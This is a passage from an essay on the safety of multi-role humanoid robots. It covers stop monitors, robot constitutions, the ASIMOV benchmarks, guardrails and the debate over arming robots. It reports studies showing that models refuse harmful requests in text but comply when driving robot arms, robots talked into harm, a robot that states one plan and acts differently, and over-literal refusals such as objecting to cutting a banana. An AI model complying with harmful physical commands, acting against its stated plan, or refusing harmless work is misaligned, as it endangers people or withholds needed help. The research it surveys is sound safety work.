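The limit of 192 milliseconds comes from a watchdog, a timer that makes the robot stop if no valid message arrives in time. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response at about 1.1 seconds, which matches the sum of the longest times if the message takes 39 milliseconds. This gives a distance of 1.8 metres before *C* is added. However, a message could take almost 192 milliseconds without triggering the watchdog, which would raise *T* to 1.27 seconds and the distance to 2.0 metres. The slowest of the twelve trials took slightly longer still.

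Neither distance fits comfortably in the cell. If a long side is open, the cell is only 1.5 metres deep, and the curtain would have to stand outside it even with the robot at the far edge. If a short side is open, the robot would have to stay in the farthest 1.0 to 1.2 metres. Unlike a fixed arm, the robot can also walk towards the curtain. At 0.5 metres per second, it would cover another 0.6 metres in 1.27 seconds, so the team restricts its route and speed.

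In home help, the safety layer would have to rely mainly on contact limits and on preventing falls, rather than on separation. Few kitchens have two clear metres around a robot, and a robot that helps someone out of a chair has to be within arm's reach.

### Predicting whether the robot can still stop

If a humanoid can stop safely from some positions and not from others, the safety layer should detect whether it can stop safely from its current position before anyone presses the emergency stop button. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to do this for a G1 that carried objects from a conveyor. They took moments from the robot's normal work, simulated an emergency stop from each and recorded whether the robot reached a stable standing pose without a fall or collision. They then focused further simulations on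 the cases the network got wrong.

On five new runs with a real G1, the network recognised 94.1% of the unsafe moments but only 70.0% of the safe ones, so a robot that stopped at every warning would often stop unnecessarily. In simulation, the network's accuracy on unsafe moments fell from 88.8% to 74.7% when the team widened the range of floor friction to include unfamiliar, grippier surfaces, because feet that can't slip a little make the robot tip over. A safety layer meant for kitchens, wet streets and mud would need to be much more accurate.

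Sun and colleagues argue that their monitor can meet the requirements of SIL 2, a safety grade roughly equivalent to performance level d. At its most cautious setting, it recognised 99.4% of unsafe moments in simulation, though it also rejected 38% of safe ones. But SIL 2 limits dangerous failures per hour, which a percentage of correct predictions doesn't measure. If the robot got into ten unsafe positions an hour, the monitor would miss one about every 16 hours. Even if only one miss in 1,000 led to danger, the rate would be about 60 times the upper limit for level d. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, say that it does not provide a certifiable guarantee.

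Another drawback of the monitor as a shared layer is that Sun and colleagues trained it for one task in one place. In most of the unsafe moments in their simulations, the robot's upper body would have hit something during the stop, so moving the furniture could change whether a stop is safe. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) come closer to a single layer for every job. They trained one stopping controller for the G1, along with two networks that estimate whether a stop will succeed, and gave none of them any information about the task. The controller learned from ordinary walking and running. In simulation, it stopped successfully from 96.4% of about 180,000 starting positions taken from recordings of people doing many other things.

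If either network predicts failure, the robot damps its joints and collapses in a more controlled way instead of trying to stay upright. In a test with 16,161 simulated stops, 797 would have failed, and the networks wrongly predicted success for only 31 of those. They also predicted failure for 1,491 stops that would have succeeded. The robot would therefore end up on the floor in about 2,290 attempts, nearly three times as many as if it had always tried to stop. If controlled falls do less damage, those extra falls may be acceptable in an empty warehouse, but not when a toddler is nearby.

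Tests on a real G1 confirmed that some movements are very hard to stop. The team triggered the stop near the riskiest moment of five movements, 30 times each, and the robot failed 28 times on the hardest one. They had not recorded the robot's pose, so they inferred the falls from the networks' own output, which weakens the evidence. The networks also receive no data from the arms. Leaving out that data improved their predictions in unfamiliar situations, but if the city robot were carrying a child, the networks could detect the extra weight only through the movement of its body and legs.

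### One set of limits or four

The main objection to a shared layer is that limits loose enough for rescue are too loose for a home. A robot pulling someone out of moving water may have to grip hard enough to hurt, and a layer that stopped at the onset of pain would make it let go. If the designer raises the force limit for every role, residents lose that protection at home. One fixed set of limits has the same problem as the example of the locked door in the flood, where no action was acceptable in all four roles.

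Supporters can reply that engineers could certify a single method of enforcing limits and store a separate table of limits for each role. Industrial standards already offer a way to protect such tables. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires checksums, which reveal altered data, and protection against unauthorised changes to safety settings.

The barrier function from earlier shows how this could work. In the home settings below, the robot must stay 0.5 metres from anyone it isn't helping, and α is 0.5 per second. In the rescue settings, the distance is 0.2 metres and α is 1 per second. Both columns use the same inequality, and the values are invented.

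| Distance to a person | Top approach speed, home settings | Top approach speed, rescue settings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.75 m/s | 1.8 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.25 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.05 m/s | 0.4 m/s |

This is a good but incomplete answer to the objection, and it gives up part of the original promise. Someone now has to justify four sets of limits, and the layer has to select the right one. If the rescue settings were still active in a kitchen, the robot could approach a toddler one metre away at more than three times the home speed, with about ten times the kinetic energy. Choosing the role would therefore also be a safety function under the rule on mode selection in ISO 13849-1.

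Roles are also a crude basis for setting limits. A rescue robot may need a firm grip on a grown man in the water and a gentle one on a baby a minute later. A home robot might have to grab a resident harder when she is falling down the stairs than it ever should otherwise. Finer limits would allow for these cases, but the safety layer would then have to recognise babies and falls, probably with a neural network, and would no longer be small or easy to certify.

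The case for a shared layer is strongest for robots on a stable wheeled base, which can usually stop by cutting the power and braking. Engineers could certify that stop now with established methods and keep it unchanged whenever the model is updated. For a walking robot, the layer still needs a balancing controller with a known failure rate. Even with that controller, the layer would prevent only the harms that its limits describe. For example, the city robot could follow a stranger home, three metres behind at walking pace, without exceeding any speed limit in the table.

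## The case for testing the robot's own judgement

Each step of following a stranger home is harmless in itself, so a robot has to understand what the steps mean together to see why following the stranger is wrong. Supporters of testing judgement therefore want the robot's own model to understand context, and they want engineers to test that understanding as carefully as they test brakes.

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) collects everyday cases in which a robot should disobey. A blind owner tells a robot guide dog to go when it isn't safe. A patient asks a nurse robot for water while someone nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest. A passenger orders a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn when nobody is watching. In each case, the robot could obey using ordinary movements.

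### Why a list of rules runs out

Sinha and colleagues give harder examples from housework. "Clean the kitchen" includes an unspoken expectation that the robot won't mix bleach with ammonia. Handing someone a blueberry is fine unless the person is one year old and the blueberry is whole. A designer could write a rule for each of these, but a kitchen with 200 objects contains 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million sets of three. Nearly all are harmless, so the designer would have to find the few that aren't, and repeat the search for each kind of person who might walk in.

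Even describing a dangerous state is difficult. Besides distances, speeds and forces, the description would have to record that one bottle holds bleach and that the bucket already contains ammonia. Delayed harm also makes testing harder. If the robot leaves a blanket on a heater while tidying, a fire may start after it has left the room, when an emergency stop is no use. A test that ended with the task would miss the fire and record a success.

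### Contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors

In September 2026 Sinha and colleagues sorted the risks of generalist robots into three groups. Contextual hazards depend on the situation and include physical and semantic dangers. Misalignment means behaviour that violates people's values even though the user meant no harm. Adversarial actors are people who misuse the robot or attack its systems. The table applies these categories to the city robot.

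| Risk | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical hazard | The robot or its surroundings enter a dangerous physical state. | It falls on the stairs. |
| Semantic hazard | The robot misses what an object or situation means. | It mixes two cleaning products. |
| Misaligned reasoning | The plan is unacceptable. | It plans to turn off a building's power while people are using the lift. |
| Misaligned action | The plan is good but the movement is bad. | It picks up a resident's glasses and crushes them. |
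| Mismatch of reasoning and action | The robot does something other than its stated plan. | It announces that it will wait for an officer, then opens the door. |
| Misuse | Someone directs it to do harm. | A resident uses it to frighten a neighbour. |
| Security or privacy attack | Someone tampers with its data, commands or sensors. | An intruder watches the household through its cameras. |

A safety layer with physical limits deals mainly with falls and collisions. It might also save the glasses, but it would do little about the other risks. Sinha and colleagues also discuss longer-term dangers, such as robots that deceive their operators or accumulate resources, though their evidence of deception comes from AI systems without bodies.

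They reject the idea that a developer can build a capable robot first and make it safe afterwards. Training recordings mostly show experts succeeding and include few failures, but recording dangerous failures could put people in danger. The robot needs a memory so that, for example, it doesn't lift a jar by a lid it loosened earlier. It should notice when a situation is unfamiliar and ask for help, though not so often that it overwhelms its operators. Hardware matters too, because a robot that can't smell may serve spoiled milk however good its model is. Its judgement is similarly limited when an officer wants to enter a flat, because no sensor can detect whether the officer has the authority to do so.

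### How a robot constitution works

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that the developer places before every request to the model. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated such rules automatically and built a benchmark, ASIMOV, to test them (*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, 2025). They named the benchmark after Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer whose three laws require robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order.

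Most of the picture questions and the rules come from one process:

1. The team takes an ordinary photograph from a robot or a head-mounted camera in a home or office.
2. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in words, proposes a dangerous addition, such as a small child or a chainsaw. An image generator adds it.
3. The model invents several contexts for the new picture. For each context it writes instructions that range from desirable to undesirable.
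4. It also writes rules against the undesirable instructions, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.
5. People vote on which instructions are undesirable, and their votes become the correct answers.

Context matters most for a robot with several roles. An instruction to pick up the chainsaw and cut off a table leg may suit a construction robot demolishing a wooden structure, but not a robot butler clearing the dining table. The picture and the movement are the same in both questions.

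Another set of questions uses injury reports from about 100 American hospitals, and a smaller set uses moral dilemmas, some from science fiction. To turn thousands of rules into a constitution, a program adds each rule only if it causes no ethical conflict and the list doesn't already cover it. The model can then look for a case where a rule gives the wrong result and write an amendment. For example, Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure anyone, which would prevent life-saving surgery, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

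### What the ASIMOV scores mean

The model decides whether each instruction is undesirable or, if it has a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. Its score is the percentage of answers that match the human votes, and random guessing scores about 50%. Sermanet and colleagues ran the test once normally and once with a model whose sense of good and bad they had deliberately corrupted, then averaged the two scores. All the results below come from Gemini 1.5 Pro.

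| Constitution | Normal model | Corrupted model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two short "good person" rules, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The headline score of 84.3% is almost 26 points higher than the score without a constitution, but most of the gain comes from the corrupted model. For the normal model, the longest constitution adds only about four points, and the two short rules do slightly better. Even the four-point gain may be overstated, because Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question. The constitution seems to be useful mainly as a backup when a model's own values go wrong. It is also about 298,000 characters long, which would slow the robot down, and few city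 officials would read it.

A score of 87.7% means the model gets about one answer in eight wrong. The benchmark concentrates on risky situations, so a robot doing ordinary chores should make mistakes less often. The mistakes can include objecting to harmless actions as well as accepting dangerous ones. In a live demonstration, the system objected to cutting a banana because its constitution included a rule against damaging fragile items. That is only annoying in a kitchen, but the same over-literal reading could stop a rescue robot from breaking a window.

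The test may also be circular, since Gemini 1.5 Pro helped write the questions and the rules and then took the test. The human votes reduce this risk, as does the result for a rival model, GPT-4 Turbo, which scored about the same on the injury questions, at around 90%.

### Later versions and newer models

ASIMOV-2.0 followed in September 2025. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) added generated videos of accidents and questions about the physical limits of a particular robot. For example, the robot must use both arms to lift anything between 10 and 20 kg and must not lift anything heavier. They tested the leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

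| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury in a written scene | 92.3% correct on average for the three models |
| Judge whether the risk is highly severe | 88.7% correct on average for the three models |
| Judge how an action would change the risk | 74% correct for the top models |
| Judge how severe the injury would be after the action | 66% correct for the top models |
| Point only to objects that the robot's limits allow | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

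The models were good at recognising danger described in writing and much worse at the judgements a robot needs to make before it moves. They were also worse with video, where GPT-5's accuracy fell by 40 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.1's by 27. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment at which a humanoid could have prevented an injury were wrong by about 0.75 seconds on average. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in that time.

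Jindal and colleagues also used only 200 examples to further train a robot-planning model to list the objects in a picture and check each one against the robot's limits. The model then broke the limits less often than any of the major models, with no significant loss of pointing accuracy. This gives supporters some encouragement, because semantic judgement can improve quickly with the right training, which is hard to say of a fixed list of rules.

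Google DeepMind released its newer planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, in July 2026. Hansen and Xu report that it outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. After stopping a humanoid for someone nearby, it resumed work only when the area was clear. According to Parada, a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person when it is uncertain. These tests suit a working robot better than asking it whether a sentence describes something undesirable. However, Google DeepMind built both the model and the benchmark, so results from an independent laboratory would be more convincing.

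### Unfair treatment, harmful orders and guardrails

Good judgement includes treating people fairly. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), by Hundt and colleagues, examines language models as robot controllers in tasks such as deciding how close to come to someone, which facial expression to show, and how to act in rescue work and home help. The team looked for direct discrimination and unsafe behaviour, and concluded that such robots risk discriminating, acting violently and breaking the law. Earlier work by Hundt had found that an existing robotics algorithm identified pictures of Black people as "human" less often than pictures of other people.

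An average score can hide this kind of failure. Suppose a rescue robot recognises 95% of people in one group and 85% in another group of the same size. Its overall score is 90%, but it misses three times as many people in the second group. Limits on the robot's force or speed would not reveal this difference. A test of its judgement would reveal it only if the results were reported separately for each group.

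Sermanet and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers talked robots into harmful actions with a 100% success rate, in some cases on commercial machines. One response is a guardrail, a separate check on the inputs or outputs of the robot's model. Sinha and colleagues cite work by Ravichandran and others on guardrails that intercept hostile prompts before they influence the robot.

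Sermanet and colleagues tried a guardrail that checks the output by asking a second model whether a command is acceptable. They tested it on seven driving situations in which an attack had already produced a harmful command. Without a constitution or extra instructions, the second model caught five of the seven, while random guessing caught four. With step-by-step reasoning and a warning about manipulation, it caught all seven. It also caught all seven with some constitutions, in one case without the reasoning or the warning. But seven cases are very few, and since every command was harmful, a guardrail that rejected everything would also have scored 100%. A useful test would include an equal number of commands that the car should obey.

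*LEASH* (2026) presents a more elaborate guardrail, which developers can add to almost any robot whose planner is a large AI model. Its three checkpoints follow the same safety policy as the planner. This makes the system consistent, but if the policy omits a hazard, all three checkpoints may miss it. Sinha and colleagues also warn that a guardrail for a general-purpose robot may need an equally broad understanding of safety. If so, the city would have to test two models.

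### Right answers and wrong movements

The most serious objection to these tests is that a model may answer correctly and then act differently. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* tested this in October 2026 by giving leading AI models the same harmful requests under different conditions. Depending on the trial, the model only answered in text, wrote a program to control a robot arm, or commanded the arm's movements directly.

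In simulation, *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports the following refusal rates across seven models.

| What the model had to do | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Answer a user in text | 73% |
| Answer in text as a robot | 84% |
| Write a program for the robot | 25% |
| Command the position of the robot's hand | 18–19% |
| Command the robot's joints | 19% |

Every model refused less often when it controlled the robot than when it answered in text. The models often refused in text even when they had the same list of objects, so a lack of information doesn't explain the difference. The team then ran six of the models on a real arm. These six refused 72% of the requests in text but 18% in 612 trials on the arm. One task, which involved a doll, accounted for 70 of the refusals on the arm. Without that task, the rate would have been about 8%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request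 in text and GPT-6 Sol refused 76%, but neither refused in any of their 201 trials on the arm.

These results cover a handful of tasks, and different instructions might have produced more refusals. They still undermine any safety case that relies on written tests alone, because one of the models with the best written answers never refused in practice. Simulation was a much better guide than written tests, with refusal rates that matched those on the real robot for each model. It therefore gives supporters of testing judgement an inexpensive way to improve their tests.

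Harmless requests can also lead to unsafe movements, even when the robot completes the task. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes SafeVLA-Bench, which checks whether a simulated robot follows its safety rules throughout a task. Models that completed more than 90% of their table-top tasks were unsafe in 18% to 28% of attempts. In a simulator of household tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful attempts broke at least one safety rule.

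Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* that a sensible plan can still lead to unsafe movement, because a separate stage generates the movements and can introduce its own errors, such as too much force. Small mistakes may also accumulate unnoticed until a later step exposes them. As a hypothetical example, if the planner chooses safely 95% of the time and the action model carries out a safe plan safely 80% of the time, only 76% of tasks are safe from start to finish. Kim and colleagues count evidence that a model shares human values as evidence of safety only when it is clearly linked to avoiding or reducing hazards. By that standard, an ASIMOV score is only a reason to expect fewer bad plans.

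### Whether the tests cover the city robot's roles

ASIMOV tells the model what job it has. Its contexts include a recycling robot beside a curious child and a robot chef with a customer waiting. The model has to use its role, but it never has to work out what that role is or whether it is genuine. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots at work, makes the related criticism that ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't address what a specific robot is permitted to do at a specific site. The answer for the city robot at the locked door depends on that permission.

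Most of the test material concerns home life. ASIMOV's pictures are based on home and office scenes, and its injury questions on civilian hospital visits. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that safety benchmarks for embodied AI are concentrated in household simulators. Hundt and colleagues include rescue, but none of these benchmarks has a separate category for police patrol or army supply. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, concludes that general common sense is not enough for specialised work. A model that can recognise that a soft toy should not go on a stove may still be unable to tell when police are allowed to enter a home.

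Adding police and military questions would also require a different way to decide the correct answers. Ordinary people can vote on whether a toddler should have a hot drink, but a majority vote doesn't determine whether a search is lawful. Jindal and colleagues also removed scenes on which their raters disagreed too much. That makes the scoring cleaner but excludes many of the decisions that matter most in emergencies. The filter might have removed a question about the simulated sinkhole, which divided the British fire commanders.

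A better test of roles would ask the same question four times and change only the role. At the locked door in the flood, forcing entry is right for the rescue role and wrong for the other three, so a model that ignored its role and always refused would score 75%. The test should give credit only when all four answers are correct, which would reduce this model's score to zero. A model that was right 90% of the time in each role, with independent errors, would get all four right in about 66% of sets.

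### The reply from supporters

Supporters can accept all these weaknesses and still argue that nothing else addresses semantic hazards. A layer that measures speed and force can't detect an allergy, bleach or a neighbour's fear. If a model's judgement prevented even half of the harms that such a layer misses, people would be safer, whether or not anyone could certify the model. This argument seems right and is a good reason to train and test judgement. It doesn't justify relaxing the physical limits, because the model's refusal rate falls from 72% to 18% when it starts moving an arm, which makes its judgement too unstable to replace them.

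One cautious arrangement would let the model refuse an order or ask for help but never loosen a limit. At home, this would usually leave a few chores unfinished. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports that on IS-Bench, a household test with 388 safety risks, models prompted to reason about safety acted more safely but completed fewer tasks. In a rescue, someone can die if a task is left unfinished. *LEASH* reports that some models become overly cautious when people are present, and a robot that did this in a flood could leave a person in the water.

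## The case for keeping armed and civilian roles in separate machines

Separate approvals, safety layers and tests of judgement are ways to make one robot safe in several roles. Some robot makers and campaigners think certain roles should never share a machine, however well it does in tests. They usually draw the line at weapons, arguing that if an army arms a model of robot, nobody should use that model in homes.

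Safety engineers generally prefer removing a hazard to controlling it, and a hypothetical fleet illustrates why. Suppose 10,000 robots each change role twice a day, and one change in a million puts a robot in the wrong role. The fleet would have about one such error every 50 days. Most of these errors would do little harm if the robots were unarmed, but if some carried rifles on military duty, a single error could send a robot into a home still holding its rifle.

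### What six robot makers promised in 2022

In October 2022 Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. The letter followed about a year of discussion among the companies, according to Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022). People had been posting videos of guns on commercial robots, including one of a rifle bolted to the back of a robot dog. Robotics 24/7's *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots* reports that users had modified robots without permission, including Boston Dynamics' robot dog, Spot.

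In *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (full text in I-Connect007, 2022), the signatories pledged not to weaponise their advanced mobile robots or the software that runs them, and not to support others in doing so. They also pledged to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk. Their reasoning applies particularly to general-purpose robots, which, unlike tanks, are widely available and can enter the buildings where people live and work.

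The letter does not define weaponising or provide for audits or penalties. The signatories also wrote that they did not object to "existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement. The Verge's *Robot makers including Boston Dynamics pledge not to weaponize their creations* (2022) points out that they can still sell robots for surveillance and reconnaissance alongside soldiers or police. Ghost Robotics, an American maker of robot dogs that sells mainly to the military and government, did not sign. Arms manufacturers have fitted guns to its robots, and its chief executive, Jiren Parikh, said the company never tries to restrict what customers do.

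Boston Dynamics, one of the two best-known signatories, has since lobbied for laws that would make much of the pledge legally binding. Robots made by the other, Unitree, have ended up with soldiers. According to The Straits Times' *How U.S. military funding propelled China's robot dogs*, Chinese state television has shown an armed Unitree robot accompanying troops on an exercise. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies. Unitree has said its robots are for civilian use, and the footage doesn't prove that the company broke the pledge, because it doesn't show who fitted the weapon or how the army obtained the robot.

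A maker's promise does little to control how a robot is used after it is sold. Unitree sold more than 5,500 humanoids and 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025. If each had gone to a different customer, properly reviewing each buyer's intended uses would have required about 94 reviews every working day, some of them for a robot dog that costs $1,600.

Unitree has also shown that a robot can be threatening without a weapon. In October 2026 it released a video of a "guardian" humanoid, the H2-X, which confronts an intruder who has a knife and smashes a car door. ETV Bharat's *Unitree's New 'Kung Fu Robot' Wants To Protect Users From Danger* (2026) reports that the company did not say whether the robot acted on its own. The video ends with a warning against dangerous modifications, and Unitree tells customers to stay two to three metres away while the robot is moving. The letter does not clearly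 rule out a robot that fights with its hands.

### Dallas and San Francisco

In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers, wounded nine other people and barricaded himself in a building. When negotiations failed, the police put an explosive on the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, steered it to him and detonated it. *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* (Har and Lauer, 2022) reports that Dallas police were the first to kill a suspect with a robot. The police chief said that other options would have exposed his officers to grave danger. The police normally used the robot to protect people from bombs, and they needed no special mount or new software to make it a weapon.

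San Francisco debated the same use in advance. A California law requires police to list their military-grade equipment and seek approval for it from local elected officials. On 29 November 2022, the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots armed with explosives when lives were at stake and no alternative was available. In *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), police chief William Scott defended this use as a last resort.

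After protests, the board reversed its approval a week later. On 6 December it voted unanimously to ban lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee, so the board could still approve limited use later (Fortune, 2022). Gordon Mar, a supervisor who changed his vote, told constituents he worried about the precedent for cities less committed to police accountability (California Globe, 2022). In nearby Oakland, police had already dropped a plan for robots armed with shotguns after a public outcry.

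The San Francisco debate was partly about what would happen after the first use. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety (2024) quotes one expert's warning that police tend to use new powers far beyond the horrific cases that justified them. Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, was less worried. He told Har and Lauer that companies had also developed explosive charges for ending sieges and body cameras with facial recognition, but police departments didn't want them. Experts agreed in 2022 that lethal police robots were still rare, which fits White's view, but there had been little time for their use to spread.

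### Bills to ban armed robots

Boston Dynamics sponsored a California bill, AB 2681, that would have made it an offence to make, sell or operate a robot with a weapon on it. The bill exempted the Pentagon and its contractors, and let police use armed robots to dispose of explosives or, in a deadly emergency, to destroy property. It would not have let police use a robot to kill a suspect with a bomb, as Dallas police did in 2016.

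The bill passed both chambers with no votes against it, according to ACLU California Action (2024), a civil liberties group. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 22 September 2024. He supported its aim but objected that police sometimes use remotely operated robots to apply less-lethal force to armed, barricaded suspects (Office of the Governor of California, *AB 2681 Veto Message*, 2024). DroneXL (2024) reported that Akilah Weber, the bill's author, felt "blindsided" by the late opposition and planned to try again.

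Massachusetts has come closer to a broad ban. The state House's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) would set a minimum of 18 months in custody for making, owning or operating an armed robot. It would also forbid using any robot to threaten a crime, harass someone or physically restrain them. The exemptions cover the Pentagon, the National Guard, defence contractors and some police work, and police would have to file quarterly reports on every use of an armed robot. The House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1, according to Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics*. But LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) shows that it was still waiting in a Senate committee at the end of August 2026, a month after the formal session had ended.

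New York police policy already forbids arming robots. CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots* describes a proposal that would make the ban permanent but would not cover drones. In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (November 2026), Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote that no laws protect Americans from police enforcement by armed drones and robots. California's rule is a partial exception, but it only requires police to get approval.

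These bills distinguish between owners more than between types of machine. Under either bill, the army could arm the same model of robot that a family uses to wash dishes.

### The argument for arming humanoids

Sankaet Pathak, Foundation's chief executive, thinks the signatories are wrong about weapons. He argues that a humanoid precise enough to recognise its target could enter a building and go straight to that target, so an army would not have to bomb the whole building (Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*). In his view, a bomb is a cheaper way to cause mass destruction, so humanoids make sense only for missions that require precision. He thinks they would spare both civilians and the soldiers who now have to enter first.

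He also argues that abstaining achieves nothing, because China and Russia are pursuing similar machines. He has suggested that having 100,000 combat robots in service could make war much less likely. In an interview for Marcus's *Robot soldiers are being built in America to fight tomorrow's wars*, he called it "backwards" to treat a humanoid with a gun as being as bad as a nuclear weapon. He sees no reason to regulate humanoids differently from armed drones, and said in July 2026 that he expected to begin testing weapons on them "as early as next year", according to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*. Foundation's financial problems may delay those tests.

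Foundation says a person will authorise any attack, in line with Pentagon rules. Its American pilot programme so far involves handling weapons but not firing them, according to Humanoid Guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles*. The company also plans trials in which the US Marines would train the robot to place explosives on doors. Co-founder Mike LeBlanc says in *American Humanoid Robots to Battle Russian Soldiers on Ukrainian Frontline* (2026) that he wants the robot eventually to use "any weapon that a human can use".

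Pathak's argument about precision is partly persuasive. A robot has no life to protect, so it could hold its fire in a dark room where a frightened soldier might shoot. But this requires a robot that can tell a fighter from someone hiding in a cupboard, and Robert Griffin, who works on humanoids at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, says that such systems can't yet handle open-ended uncertainty. The comparison with a bomb also holds only if the commander would otherwise have bombed the building. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, argues that autonomous weapons make it easier to go to war. If she is right, commanders will sometimes send robots into buildings they would otherwise have left alone.

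Even if Pathak is right on every point, his arguments support building armed humanoids, not arming the model that works in homes. An army could buy a combat humanoid from a separate production line. The reasons for sharing a design are mostly commercial. Foundation uses data from warehouses and shipyards to train robots for war zones, and two designs would roughly double its engineering work.

### Governments that want the factories

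Some governments see civilian robot factories as a source of military supplies in a war, so they are unlikely to require household robots that nobody can convert to military use. In July 2026 the United States banned most imports of new humanoid models, partly to build an industrial base that it called critical to "dominating on the battlefield". For a robot to count as American, domestic parts must make up more than 65% of its component costs until the end of 2028, and 75% from 2029.

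China will require export licences for some advanced robots from 29 December 2026 because it considers them useful to both civilians and soldiers. According to *China nu mai vrea ca unii dintre cei mai avansați roboți*, a Romanian report that cites the Associated Press, the criteria for legged robots include a weight of at least 80 kg or a top speed of at least 20 km/h. The rules also cover advanced robotic hands, though most two-legged humanoids should fall outside them. These criteria describe what a robot can do, not whether it carries a weapon.

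Newsmax's *Lawmakers Push Bill to Ban Government Use of Chinese Robots* (2026) describes a bill from US senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer that would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese robots. The senators similarly fear that China might use the robots to collect data or control them remotely.

### Four ways to separate the machines

A maker could separate its civilian and military products by several methods, and each would need some check after the sale.

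| Method | What the maker does | How to check after sale | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different hardware | Gives the home robot weaker motors or a different body | Measure its grip, speed and load | Housework needs enough strength to use a gun |
| Locked attachments | Makes the robot reject tools without an approved chip | Inspect the seals and try an unapproved tool | An owner can bolt on a weapon or put one in its hand |
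| Sales terms | Forbids arming the robot or reselling it for armed use | Trace serial numbers and visit buyers | An army can refuse the visit |
| Software keys | Makes home robots run only software signed for homes | Have a security chip report what is running | An owner can replace the computer |

Hands are the main difficulty with the first two methods. Pulling a typical pistol trigger takes about as much force as lifting a 2.5 kg bag, so a robot too weak to fire a pistol would also be too weak to carry the shopping. Chips can stop a robot from powering an unapproved tool, but a rifle with its own radio-controlled trigger needs no power from the robot. Hardware limits work better against heavy weapons, because a home robot that can lift only 5 kg is of little use for carrying a machine gun and its ammunition.

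The maker digitally signs each program with a secret key, and a chip in the robot checks the signature before the program runs. If the civilian and military lines have different keys, a home robot will reject combat software. However, a general-purpose model may not need combat software to do harm. Leading models seldom refused harmful requests when they controlled a real robot arm, so a home model that was never trained on weapons might still follow an instruction to pick one up and point it.

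The signatories promised to explore technical features, which could include a detector that stops the robot when it is holding a gun. Suppose that 100,000 home robots each pick up 200 objects a day and the detector wrongly sees a gun once in every 10,000 objects. It would stop robots 2,000 times a day because it mistook things like hair dryers, drills and toys for guns. An error rate of one in a million would reduce this to 20 stops a day, which owners might accept. But the detector would have missed the explosive in Dallas, since a package of explosive can look like any other package.

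Makers could enforce their sales terms by remotely switching off a robot when they learn of a breach. This would be their most effective penalty, but it requires the remote access that worries Cotton and Schumer. A shutdown based on a false report could also kill someone, for example if the robot was carrying a casualty through a flood.

How well these measures work depends on who wants to arm the robot. Locks and keys would stop most hobbyists and make others leave evidence of tampering. Police forces could bypass them with an engineer's help, but they keep records and answer to courts, so a law that requires reports, like the Massachusetts bill, could restrain them. An army at war has engineers, secrecy and a strong motive, so separation would mostly make conversion slower and more expensive.

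### Unarmed police and army robots

All four of the city robot's roles are unarmed, so any signatory could sell it to the city without breaking the pledge. Ventresca (2022) reports in *6 robot makers just promised not to weaponize their tech* that Boston Dynamics itself has proposed military uses such as inspection, rescue and logistics, and that police and fire departments send Spot into dangerous places to look around.

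"Unarmed" covers a wide range of military work. The city robot could carry radio batteries, then ammunition, then a soldier's rifle while he climbs a wall, then an explosive charge that it leaves against a door. In the last job it would be taking part in an attack without firing a shot. The letter doesn't say where in this sequence a robot becomes a weapon. A city could set a firm limit by excluding ammunition and explosives from the supply role, though the army might then prefer another robot.

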